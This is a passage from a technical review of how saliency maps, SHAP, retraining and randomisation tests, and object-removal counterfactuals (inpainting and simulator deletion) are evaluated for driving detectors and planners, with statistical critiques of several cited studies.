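Grad-CAM and RISE have almost equal pointing and insertion scores, but most of RISE's hot area lies outside the object. Li and colleagues attribute this to masked images that differ too much from the training data. RISE's offset may be a simpler explanation. If the object scores 1 and irrelevant background scores 0.5, the background lies exactly at the threshold, and a little noise puts about half of it into the hot area. This explanation does not apply if the researchers rescaled each map's lowest value to zero before applying the threshold.

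For SHAP, the score depends on how the test handles ties. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so the "hottest point" is a region of hundreds or thousands of pixels. *Quantus*, a widely used package for testing explanations, counts a hit if any of these pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead picked one pixel at random from the region, and most of the advantage of KernelSHAP and LIME disappeared. If a superpixel covers a pedestrian's arm and a large piece of the van behind it, the Quantus rule always counts a hit, but a randomly picked pixel would probably miss the pedestrian.

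*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) notes that saliency benchmarks have long corrected for centre bias, the advantage that maps with a central hot spot gain when subjects are in the centre of the image. It also warns that the usual evaluation scores are too unreliable to support trustworthy rankings of attribution methods.

A saliency map can miss the object and still correctly show what the classifier used. Li and colleagues searched for photographs in which the classifier was confident and the Grad-CAM map had a good insertion score, but the map's hottest point missed the object. In some of these, the map for "person" highlighted a motorbike or a horse, which a pointing test would have counted as a failure. They also found images that contained a motorbike but no person, in which the classifier still reported a person. These are selected examples, but they support the maps, since the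 motorbike alone was enough to produce the label.

### Retraining without the highlighted pixels

ROAR (Remove and Retrain) tries to solve the fill problem by training a network on images that contain the fill. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with a constant colour, trains a new network on the modified training images, and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed pixels held information that the task requires.

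However, the new network may use different evidence. Suppose two traffic lights always show the same colour and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map highlights the left light, so ROAR removes that light from every image. The new network learns to use the light on the right and is just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. ROAR's score therefore depends on what information remains in the images, even if the original network never used it.

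The shape of the removed area can also leak information. Suppose the maps for a traffic-sign classifier cover each sign exactly. Removing those pixels leaves a triangular hole where there was a warning sign and a round hole where there was a speed-limit sign. The new network can use the holes to tell the two types of sign apart, so its accuracy stays high and the maps again look worse than they are.

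ROAD (Remove and Debias) reduces this leak by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the edge of the hole harder to detect. It then tests the original network without retraining. The filling works best for small or scattered gaps. If the map covers a whole lead car, ROAD fills the space with a smooth blend of the surrounding colours, which has no lane markings and doesn't look much like a road.

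### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should differ from the trained network's map. The usual test replaces the weights with random values one layer at a time, starting near the output, and compares the map after each step with the trained network's map. A second version trains a network on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

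Guided backpropagation, which traces fine detail back to the pixels, fails the random-weights test because it acts much like an edge detector. Its maps look sensible whatever the network has learned. In a related test, Li and colleagues compared the maps for the most and least likely classes in each image. These should differ, just as a map for "cat" should differ from a map for "bed". The correlation was 0.99 for guided backpropagation, 0.013 for Grad-CAM and −0.239 for RISE, so Grad-CAM and RISE did well.

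People may still trust a method that fails the random-weights tests. *DExT* (2022), a study of object detectors, combined guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image. This combination ranked as the most trustworthy in both the study's numerical tests and its tests with people. The networks and the exact method differ from those in the random-weights tests, so the results do not directly conflict, but they are a reason not to accept a map just because it looks clear.

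The random-weights test is easy for RISE and KernelSHAP to pass. They use only the model's outputs, so their maps will almost always change when random weights change those outputs. The test is more demanding for Grad-CAM, but it still doesn't detect the errors that matter most in traffic. A Grad-CAM map that highlights a pedestrian and a parked car equally, even though the model didn't use the car, can still pass by changing completely when the weights are randomized. Grad-CAM passes the random-weights test, yet in the unseen-strip test it highlighted a region that the network could not use.

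The size of the change is also hard to interpret. If the tester randomises only the layers after the last convolution, Grad-CAM still uses the original feature maps and only the channel weights change. The new map may therefore resemble the old one because both show where the objects are. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG16 and treated the result as a complementary check, citing known shortcomings of tests that start from the output layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a transformer and measured the change with two kinds of correlation, which fell at different rates.

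### Grids and pasted objects

The grid pointing game joins several photographs of different classes into one image, for example a cat, a bus, a chair and a boat in a 2 by 2 grid. The map for "bus" should then highlight the cell with the bus. *How to Probe* (2025) scores cell $i$ by its share of the positive attribution $A^+$:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in \text{cell } i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a flat one scores 0.25. Because the tester chooses the position of each photograph, a central hot spot can't score well. The right answer is still uncertain, since the network processes the whole grid and could respond to the boat when it scores "bus". The unseen-strip test is stricter because its network had no connection to the strip.

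The grid is also easier than a street scene. Its photographs belong to different classes, unlike several cars in a street, so one weight per channel may be enough for Grad-CAM to separate them. Each cell fills a quarter of the image, whereas a distant pedestrian fills about 0.03% of a 1600 by 900 pixel frame.

Li and colleagues pasted 53 kinds of object into 100 kinds of scene, which gave about 2.6 million training images. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images for both. A dog pasted into a kitchen should therefore matter to the first classifier but not to the second.

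On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's average score on the pasted object was 0.754 for the object classifier and 0.261 for the scene classifier. On VGG16, the scores were 0.436 and 0.114. Grad-CAM correctly scored the object lower for the scene classifier, but still gave it some importance even though it carried no information about the scene. Some of that importance may be accurate, since a pasted object can disturb a scene classifier without helping it.

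Grad-CAM did worse when Li and colleagues measured the object's share of all the heat, separating the two ResNet50 classifiers less well than the four other gradient-based methods in the test. They attribute this to its 7 by 7 grid, which spread heat beyond the object's edges. They left out RISE because masking methods take too long. With 4,000 masks for each of the 378,830 test images, RISE would have needed about 1.5 billion model runs.

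Another advantage of pasting in objects is that the tester still has the original scene, so a deletion test can restore the real background instead of using a black patch. Li and colleagues did not use this advantage in their insertion tests. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* recommends replacing pixels with those from a paired source image when testing edited photographs.

### A marker on every car

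In the doctoral thesis *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, Hogan (2025) tested whether KernelSHAP could find a shortcut planted in a detector. The images came from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, so they show small objects from above rather than the view from a car. Hogan put a marker at the centre of every box labelled "car" in the training images, then trained a YOLOv5 detector on the marked images and a control detector on the unmarked ones.

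Hogan's version of KernelSHAP explains one detection at a time, using a match score like D-RISE's as the output. It enlarges the detection's box by 50%, divides only this area into superpixels and fills the hidden ones with the image's average colour.

On a marked car, the map for the biased detector highlighted the marker. The map for the control detector highlighted the front bumper and the roof, and gave the marker a slightly negative score. Without the marker, the biased detector called the same car a van. When Hogan placed a marker on a bus, the biased detector called the bus a car, and the map for "bus" showed the marker as evidence against that label.

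Hogan then ran the test on a random tenth of a VisDrone test set. The hottest point fell on the marker in 92% of cases. For the control detector, it fell inside the predicted box in 98% of cases and inside the human-drawn box in 75%. Chance could account for part of the 98%, because the map covers only the predicted box and a margin. If the map was 50% wider and 50% taller than the box, a random point would fall inside the box 44% of the time.

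The 92% figure has a similar weakness, because the marker was always at the centre of the car and a method that favoured the centre would also find it. The control detector's map is evidence against this explanation, but it is only one example. A better test would put the marker in a different place on each car, or count how often the control detector's maps also pointed to it.

A stricter measure required the top superpixel to overlap the marker with an IoU of at least 0.5. The results were worse for small objects:

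| Size of box | Top superpixel matches marker | Deletion score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 27 pixels across) | 52% | 0.181 | 0.659 |
| Medium (27 to 45 pixels) | 70% | 0.165 | 0.720 |
| Large (over 45 pixels) | 70% | 0.153 | 0.742 |

Even "large" objects here can be small compared with those in most image collections. KernelSHAP can therefore find a strong shortcut on small objects, though less reliably as they get smaller. The method covers only the area near the target, so it could not have found a shortcut elsewhere in the frame, such as a traffic light that made the detector more likely to report cars below it.

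Hogan also tested Grad-CAM on YOLOv5 without a planted shortcut. Adding noise where the maps were hottest made about 38% of the detections disappear or move too far to match, and lowered the confidence of the rest by 77.5% on average. The thesis does not compare these results with the effect of the same amount of noise elsewhere, so they do not show how much the maps helped find the important pixels.

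In images recorded by a car in traffic, Grad-CAM maps for "traffic light" were hot across the top of the frame, with a sharp boundary about 220 pixels down. Most lights in the dataset lay in that area, and Hogan concludes that the detector had learned to focus on it. This is plausible, but testing it would require moving a light below the boundary and checking whether the detector missed it.

### Traffic signs with matched and shuffled backgrounds

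In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested the common rule of thumb that a classifier is healthy if it relies on the object and unhealthy if it relies on the background. They made six datasets of computer-generated German traffic signs, each with 82 classes and, per class, 500 training images and 600 test images.

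In three datasets, the background matched the sign. For example, a wildlife warning stood in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the backgrounds were shuffled, so they gave no clue to the class. Each group had one dataset with only frontal views, one with moderately varied camera angles and one with highly varied angles.

Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the older ResNet50. They then computed KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM maps for 16,400 frontal test images with matched backgrounds. KernelSHAP used 1,000 samples per image, a fill of zero and a 7 by 7 grid of squares, each 32 pixels wide. For each map, they calculated the share of the positive scores that lay on the sign:

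$$\text{share on sign}=\frac{\text{sum of positive scores on the sign}}{\text{sum of all positive scores}}$$

The rendering software provided the exact outline of each sign. If networks learn to use matched backgrounds, training on them should lower this share.

| Network and training views | KernelSHAP, shuffled | KernelSHAP, matched | Grad-CAM, shuffled | Grad-CAM, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
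| ConvNeXt-Small, frontal | 0.659 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, medium | 0.654 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.588 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 0.644 | 0.639 | 0.561 | 0.511 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, frontal | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, medium | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.816 | 0.701 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 0.643 | 0.629 | 0.844 | 0.767 |
| ResNet50, frontal | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.919 | 0.904 |
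| ResNet50, medium | 0.736 | 0.730 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| ResNet50, high | 0.737 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.916 |

The share fell as expected in eight of nine cases for KernelSHAP and seven of nine for Grad-CAM. The most striking exception is ConvNeXt-Small on frontal views, where matched training appears to have made the network rely more on the background according to KernelSHAP but less according to Grad-CAM. The difference is too large to come from the choice of test images, but it could partly reflect chance differences between networks, because each share comes from a single training run.

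The methods also disagree about which network relies more on the sign. On shuffled frontal views, Grad-CAM puts 82% of its positive score on the sign for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 55% for ConvNeXt-Small, while KernelSHAP puts 64% and 66% there. An auditor who required at least 60% on the sign would reject ConvNeXt-Small using Grad-CAM but accept it using KernelSHAP.

Background attention did not identify poor classifiers either. After 100 rounds of training on frontal views, ConvNeXt-Small had these accuracies:

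| Training backgrounds | Test with matched backgrounds | Test with shuffled backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 99.89% | 99.80% |
| Shuffled | 99.88% | 99.83% |

Networks trained on matched backgrounds did better in every comparison when the test backgrounds also matched, but the gains were tiny, about five images out of 49,200 in the table. They did slightly worse when the test backgrounds did not match. Using the background was therefore a reasonable strategy for roads like those in the training data, and a risk only if signs appeared in unusual places.

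A network may also use the background to find the sign's outline. Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, so the outline no longer helped to identify the class. KernelSHAP's share on the sign rose by between 0.027 and 0.080, in most cases more than the change from shuffling the backgrounds. They conclude that the network had used the background to recognise shapes. The single-shape networks also learned only 25 classes instead of 82, which may explain part of the rise.

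The coarse squares affect the shares too, since a square on the edge of a sign includes some background. Sielemann and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 grids. The shares fell, but the order of the shapes stayed the same, with rectangular signs highest and triangular signs lowest. Some of the fall may be noise, because 1,000 samples are few for 784 regions and the formula counts every accidental positive score in the background.

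The study shows that a low share on the sign is not a reliable warning by itself. It doesn't test whether the maps can separate objects, because each image shows one large sign near the centre. In dense traffic, the "background" of a sign includes other signs, vehicles and people, any of which may be relevant to the driving decision.

### Equally good models with different explanations

Real driving data comes with no known correct explanations, so researchers often compare explanations with each other. Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared gradient-based methods with masking methods such as D-RISE for driving detectors in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*. They also varied the dataset and the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts image features, to see how each affected the explanations. When explanations differ between backbones,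 the method may be unstable, or the detectors may use different evidence.

*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) measured how much explanations differ between models that perform about equally well. The study used 2,131 short nuScenes scenes in which people had labelled the objects relevant to the car's action. The models' inputs were descriptions of how objects were positioned and moving relative to each other, such as whether a pedestrian was "close" to the car, rather than pixels.

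The researchers trained 100 models based on decision trees, all of which performed similarly. They also trained 116 graph neural networks, which process all the objects in a scene together, and kept the 32 that performed nearly as well as the best one. They used SHAP to rank about 40 input features for each model and measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's $W$, where 1 means identical rankings.

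$W$ averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. It would average about 0.03 for 32 unrelated rankings, so the graph networks agreed only slightly more than chance. When the models identified the relevant object correctly, the average was higher, at 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the graph networks. The tree models agreed much more on which few features mattered most than on the full ranking.

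These differences could arise even if SHAP was right, because one model may respond to a pedestrian's distance and another to the pedestrian's direction of movement, and both may choose the right action. Errors in the SHAP estimates could also cause some of the disagreement, but the study does not measure them separately.

If KernelSHAP finds a shortcut planted in a retrained copy of the driving model, an auditor learns only that the method can detect that kind of shortcut, not what the original model uses. Spieker and colleagues suggest leaving out objects that an explanation identified as relevant and studying how the results change.

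## Removing whole objects by inpainting or simulation

To test whether an object affected a driving decision, an auditor can remove it from the scene and run the driving model again. In a camera image, inpainting replaces the object with background invented by an image generator. In a simulator, the auditor can delete the object itself. Both methods give each object a single score, so the auditor doesn't have to sum or average the pixels of a saliency map.

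### Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis

Panda and colleagues call their removal test for camera images Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA). It has five steps:

1. A detector, YOLOv8, puts a box around every object it recognises in a front-camera frame.
2. A segmentation model, SAM 2, turns each box into an exact outline.
3. Google's Gemini image editor removes one object and paints plausible background in its place. Repeating this for every object gives one edited image per object.
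4. The driving model plans $K$ trajectories for the original image and $K$ for each edited one. The trajectories differ because the model samples them at random, so the analyst averages each set point by point into a mean trajectory $\bar p$.
5. The analyst measures how far the two mean trajectories lie apart.

For a trajectory of $T$ points, the average deviation (AD) and the final deviation (FD) are

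$$\mathrm{AD}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}}-\bar p_t^{\,\text{original}}\big\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{FD}=\big\lVert \bar p_T^{\,\text{edited}}-\bar p_T^{\,\text{original}}\big\rVert$$

A model might plan to stop for a pedestrian but drive on when the pedestrian is removed from the scene. If each plan has four points, and the corresponding points are 0, 1, 3 and 8 metres apart, the average distance (AD) is 3 metres and the final distance (FD) is 8 metres. CVAA ranks the objects in a frame by AD.

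Neither measure needs a record of what a human driver did, because both compare only the model's own outputs. They also ignore the direction of a change, so an object whose removal makes the car speed up can have the same AD as one whose removal makes it swerve. An auditor who wants to explain braking therefore also has to look at the planned speed.

### Results for Alpamayo 1

Panda and colleagues applied CVAA to Alpamayo 1, using their 210 crowded nuScenes frames. This produced Counter-nuScenes, a dataset of 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They ran the model on every pair three times, with a different random seed each time. The table gives the deviations in metres for the main classes.

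| Class | Objects | Mean AD | Middle half of AD values | Mean FD | Share ranked first in their frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
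| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 | 5.0% |

Most removals changed the plan very little, and a few large changes account for much of each average. For cars, the mean is close to the 75th percentile, and the largest change is 7.782 metres.

Traffic lights have a higher mean than people or cars, despite their small size in the image. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gives them appropriate weight. But fire hydrants have an even higher mean, though they should rarely affect a car's path. There were only 17 hydrants, so their high mean may be due to chance.

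As a baseline for the last column, an average object would come first in about 6.9% of cases if the rankings were random (210 first places among 3,062 objects). Buses and trucks come first much more often than this, people and traffic lights only slightly more often, and cars less often.

Larger objects tended to have larger effects, but the correlation between AD and mask area was only 0.25, so area accounts for about 6% of the variation in AD. The top-ranked objects averaged 38,706 pixels, compared with 13,932 for the second-ranked. Part of this difference may reflect distance, since near objects look larger. But removing a large object also means generating more of the image, which may itself add to the measured effect. Inpainting equally large patches of empty road would help separate the two explanations.

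Some rankings look wrong by a careful driver's standards. In one frame, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. In another, a traffic light whose signal was not visible from the camera ranked above the car immediately ahead. These could be real faults in the driving model or noise.

### Rankings that change with the random seed

Objects rarely kept their rank when Panda and colleagues changed the seed:

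| | Ranked by AD | Ranked by FD |
|---|---|---|
| All objects: exact rank kept | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| All objects: rank moved by two places or fewer | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Top-three objects: exact rank kept | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| Top-three objects: stayed in the top three | 39.7% | 39.5% |

The paper's text gives 14.6% and 16% as the shares of objects that stayed in the top three, but its table shows that these are the shares that kept their exact rank.

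The rankings are still better than random. If three runs ranked 15 objects at random, an object would get the same rank in all three about 0.4% of the time. A top-three object would stay in the top three in both other runs 4% of the time, or 20% with only one other run. An object's rank by AD varied over 4.7 places on average, compared with about 7.5 for three random rankings. So the scores contain some information, but too little to identify the object behind a single decision with confidence.

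Panda and colleagues' conclusion that the model rarely relies on one object doesn't follow from the unstable ranks. All three runs used the same images and model weights, and only the random sampling changed. If sampling noise is about as large as the effect of removing an object, the ranks will be unstable even if the model relies on one object.

Noise also raises the scores themselves. AD is a distance, so it cannot be negative, and any random difference between the two sets of trajectories pushes it above zero. If the sampled points scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each direction, and the two sets are independent, the expected distance between the two means at a given point is

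$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{K}}$$

even when the object has no effect. With a scatter of 0.5 metres and six samples (invented values), this is 0.36 metres, slightly more than the mean AD for cars. Averaging the AD over three seeds makes the figure more precise but does not bring it closer to zero. Using the same seed for both images would cancel some of the noise. However, Alpamayo 1 also writes a text explanation, and if a small change in the image alters one word of it, the later random choices may no longer match.

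The remedy is a control in which the auditor removes nothing, runs the original image with different seeds, and calculates the AD between those runs. A removal counts as having an effect only if its AD is larger than nearly all of these values. Panda and colleagues report no such control, so readers cannot tell how much of a typical AD of 0.3 or 0.5 metres comes from removing the object.

Removing a red light changed the trajectory by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. The FD was 2.241 metres for red lights and 0.672 for green. The model may be obeying red lights, but sampling noise could also produce a difference this large, and software could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. When a car is waiting at a red light, some of its sampled plans may stay put while others set off. If each of six samples has an equal chance of staying or moving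 10 metres, two sets of plans for the same unedited image will end about 2.3 metres apart on average, which is as large as the FD reported for removing a red light. Comparing the light with other objects in the same frame would help, because sampling noise would raise all their scores.

In 148 of the 210 frames, the top object's AD was more than two standard deviations above the frame's average, which Panda and colleagues interpret as disproportionate influence. This is hard to distinguish from chance, because they picked the highest of many values, and with a distribution this lopsided, the highest of 15 random values is typically that far above the mean. They also link the most extreme frames, with values up to 4.52 standard deviations, to sparse scenes with one dominant object. This can't be true of the top value, because none of $n$ numbers can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations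 above their mean, so a frame with a value of 4.52 must contain at least 22 objects.

Removing an object also brought the model's best trajectory closer to the recorded drive in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues see this as evidence that the model does not simply track the most safety-critical object. We would also expect this result if removals moved the plan in random directions.

### Inside the model

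Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal values for the original and edited images, using one minus the cosine similarity. This measure is zero when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and can never be negative. In the vision encoder, the first part of the model, it averaged about −0.0000001 at the removed object's position. They attribute the negative sign to the inpainted area being more self-consistent than the original. A rounding error is more likely, which would mean that the encoder's values barely differed.

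That would be surprising if the edit had replaced a bus with empty road. Perhaps the comparison used the wrong positions or the wrong pair of images. Until someone explains this, the internal results are weak evidence about how the removal affects the plan.

In 16.9% of the edited images, the signal passed to the trajectory module changed less than the median, but the plan's accuracy changed more than the median. Panda and colleagues suggest that the object affects the plan through another route in the model. Random sampling in the trajectory module could produce the same pattern, so a no-removal control would be useful here too.

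### The claim about pixel maps

Panda and colleagues justify CVAA partly by claiming that pixel-level explanations can confuse an object's importance with its position, the mask or occlusion. They don't test this claim, because they report no Grad-CAM, RISE or SHAP maps to compare with the removal scores. The three papers they cite for the claim don't test it either.

In all three, "salient" means what a driver ought to notice. A sign or traffic light is salient if it would directly influence the car's next decision if there were no other vehicles on the road. People assigned these labels, so the labels describe what should matter, not what a model used.

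- *On Salience-Sensitive Sign Classification in Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning* (2021) trains networks to predict whether people labelled a sign as salient, with 76% accuracy.
- Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Salient Sign Detection in Safe Autonomous Driving*, train a sign detector with a loss function that gives salient signs four times the normal weight. The detector then found more of the salient signs, and more signs overall.
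- Greer, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Traffic Light Detection Using Salience-Sensitive Loss*, do the same for traffic lights and also find more of the salient ones.

Only 9,051 of the 30,566 labelled traffic lights were salient, because many belonged to another lane or junction. An auditor reading a heat map therefore has to know which light it highlights, as with several cars in one frame. Greer and colleagues also point out that the nearest or largest object is not always the most important. This is a reason to distrust a score that rises with size, but it is not evidence that Grad-CAM, RISE or SHAP produces such scores.

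A direct test would compute Grad-CAM, RISE and SHAP maps for Alpamayo 1's trajectory, convert them into object scores and compare these with the removal scores that exceed the noise. In the closest existing comparison, Wen and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's object scores disagreed with removal scores in one small vision-language model, but they used everyday scenes and written descriptions.

### Blank cameras and a single still

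Alpamayo 1 normally receives views from several cameras. Panda and colleagues set every view except the front one to zero, for both the original and the edited images. The blank views alone cannot explain a difference between the model's outputs for the two, but they may change how the model uses the front view, similar to the missingness bias that black patches cause. They also hide objects at the sides that might otherwise influence the plan.

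The model also received one still image instead of a sequence. A still doesn't show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is walking towards the road or away from it, or whether the lead car is slowing down. Removing them may therefore have a different effect in normal use, where the input shows how they move. Restricting the input makes editing much easier, because with several cameras and frames the object has to be removed from every picture that shows it.

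### Human checks of the edited images

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out this harder kind of removal in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested three models that write out their reasoning before planning a trajectory (AutoVLA, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5) on scenes from a set of 349 real driving events.

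For each scene, they selected the object described as important in the model's own reasoning. A detector found the object, a segmentation model outlined it, and a video version of the segmentation model tracked the outline through later frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object, then checked and corrected the outlines by hand.

To choose a removal tool, they had five people rate a sample of edited frames from three candidates on a scale from 1 to 5:

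| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited frame look real? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Has the object gone, with good background in its place? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Have its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Is the rest of the image unchanged? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear can edit beyond the object's outline, which probably explains its large lead on shadows and glare. The ratings don't measure the quality of Counter-nuScenes, because Panda and colleagues used a different tool for it.

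Manalu and colleagues then inspected the final images and excluded any scene where traces still identified the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights. They edited the images for 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They compared original and edited images using the same seed. Excluding failed edits makes the comparisons cleaner, but it may remove many night-time and wet-road scenes, where glare and reflections are common.

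Even when people rate an inpainted image highly, a driving model may not treat the edited area as ordinary road, because it may respond to faint textures that people overlook. Inpainting a piece of empty road would also test for this.

After the removals, the models' new reasoning no longer described the removed object as present or relevant, which suggests that the edits worked, at least judging by the text. But the new trajectory did not always match the new reasoning. Manalu and colleagues give examples of these mismatches but do not report how far the removals moved the trajectories, so their study cannot be used to check the effect sizes in Counter-nuScenes.

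On unedited images, when Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text described a move left or right, its trajectory ended on that side in 71 of 155 cases, which is close to chance. The figure was 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 66 of 74 for AutoVLA on the same driving events. Some of the mismatches may come from curved roads, where a small move to the left can still end on the right. Even so, an auditor of the Alpamayo models should measure the trajectory rather than rely on the text to determine which way the car will go.

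Another limitation of choosing objects from the model's reasoning is that the test will leave out any object the reasoning never mentions, such as a parked car that makes the model slow down. CVAA removes every detected object, so it could find such a bias if the effect were large enough to stand out from the noise.

### Deleting objects in a simulator

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez remove objects without editing images. Their planner, PlanT 2.0, receives a map and a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images. Each entry gives an object's box, position, heading and class, so deleting an entry removes that object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged.

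Over more than 80,000 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, they used these removals to test whether the planner's attention weights identify the objects that affect its plan. If removing object $o$ changes the planned speed by $\Delta v_o$ and moves the planned path by $\mathrm{ADE}_o$ on average, its relevance is

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\mathrm{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

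The denominators are the noise thresholds obtained by reordering the list, a kind of control that CVAA lacks. An object is relevant if $R_o$ exceeds 1.

They computed attention scores in three ways: adding the weights across layers, multiplying them through the layers, or using only the last layer. They then ranked the objects by score and counted every object above the first sharp drop as relevant according to attention.

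The table shows the results for summing the weights. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention identified, and precision is the share of identified objects that were relevant.

| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object identified | Precision, two objects identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, one lane each way | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% | 25.8% |
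| Straight road, several lanes | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Junction, one lane each way | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% | 49.4% |
| Junction, several lanes | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

The table reports recall and precision each at the setting that suits it best. For recall, a small drop in attention was enough to separate the groups, while for precision, attention had to drop by a factor of two. No single setting achieved both sets of results.

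Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute much of the pattern to a preference for the object directly ahead. PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a rule-based driver that sets its speed according to the vehicle in front. On a single-lane road, that vehicle is usually the only one that can matter, so attention rarely misses it. But attention also highlights it when it has no effect on the plan, which lowers precision. In one junction scene, attention highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the planner's path.

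The low precision may partly reflect how the study defines relevance. A car that lowers the planned speed by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant because the change is below the threshold, although a passenger would notice it. Removing one object at a time also misses redundant causes, as in the example of two red lights. If attention highlights two redundant objects, the study counts both as false alarms, even though together they determine the plan.

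### Adding objects to an empty road

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) addresses redundancy by adding one object to an empty road, instead of removing one from a scene, and measuring how much the planned trajectory changes.

In one example, a car wants to turn left at a T-junction but has to yield to two approaching vehicles. Removing either vehicle doesn't change the car's decision, because the other still blocks the turn. Adding either vehicle to an empty road makes the car stop, so both count as relevant.

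Adding objects has the opposite weakness, since it misses causes that work only in combination. The two tests therefore complement each other:

| | Effect of adding one object to an empty scene | Effect of removing one object from the full scene |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two objects is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Both objects are needed | 0 | 1 |

With two objects, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is 1/2 in both cases. Reporting the effects separately keeps the information that the average loses. With three redundant causes, removing any two would not change the output, because the third would remain.

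Lusvarghi and colleagues used the adding test to train a model that predicts an object's relevance without rerunning the planner, which came from the open-source driving system Autoware. They generated 10,000 scenes containing only vehicles, all at one T-junction without traffic lights. In one scene, a vehicle turning across the junction shifted the planned trajectory by 6.1 metres on average. A vehicle that stopped and yielded had no effect, although human annotators in an earlier dataset had labelled such vehicles as important.

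The learned model estimates the shift in metres from an object's position, speed, heading and predicted path, and from the state of the car. Its typical error was 0.5 metres, and it explained 79% of the variation in the test data. These two figures imply that always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.1 metres. The model takes 0.9 milliseconds per object, while Autoware takes about 160 milliseconds to plan a new trajectory.

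This speed lets a car choose which objects get more computing time. It matters less in an audit, because the auditor has time to rerun the planner and avoid the extra error. The learned model also covers only one junction and one type of object. Lusvarghi and colleagues draw its estimates as heat maps of the road seen from above. Each cell covers 2 by 2 metres and shows the highest relevance any object there could have, so the maps do not show which pixels a camera model used.

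### What a simulator can hold constant

Simulation removes several sources of error that remain with inpainting:

| | Inpainting a real image | Deleting an object in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Area behind the object | The generator invents it | The simulator knows it |
| Shadows and reflections | May remain | Disappear if the simulator renders them |
| Several cameras and frames | Each needs a consistent edit | All follow from the same changed scene |
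| Adding one object to an empty scene | Requires removing everything else first | Requires placing one object |
| Appearance of the rest of the scene | Real | Artificial |

The last row shows the drawback of this control, which is that a camera model trained on real roads may respond differently to rendered ones. The two simulator studies avoid this problem only because their planners received information about objects instead of images. The studies show how removing and adding objects works as a test of a planner, but not how a camera model handles small, overlapping objects.

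Rendering camera images with and without an object would close part of this gap and allow a direct check of inpainting. The auditor could render a junction with a parked van, remove the van by inpainting, and compare the model's plan for the edited image with its plan for the same junction rendered without the van. Any difference beyond the sampling noise would come from the edit, including any wrong guess about what the van hid.
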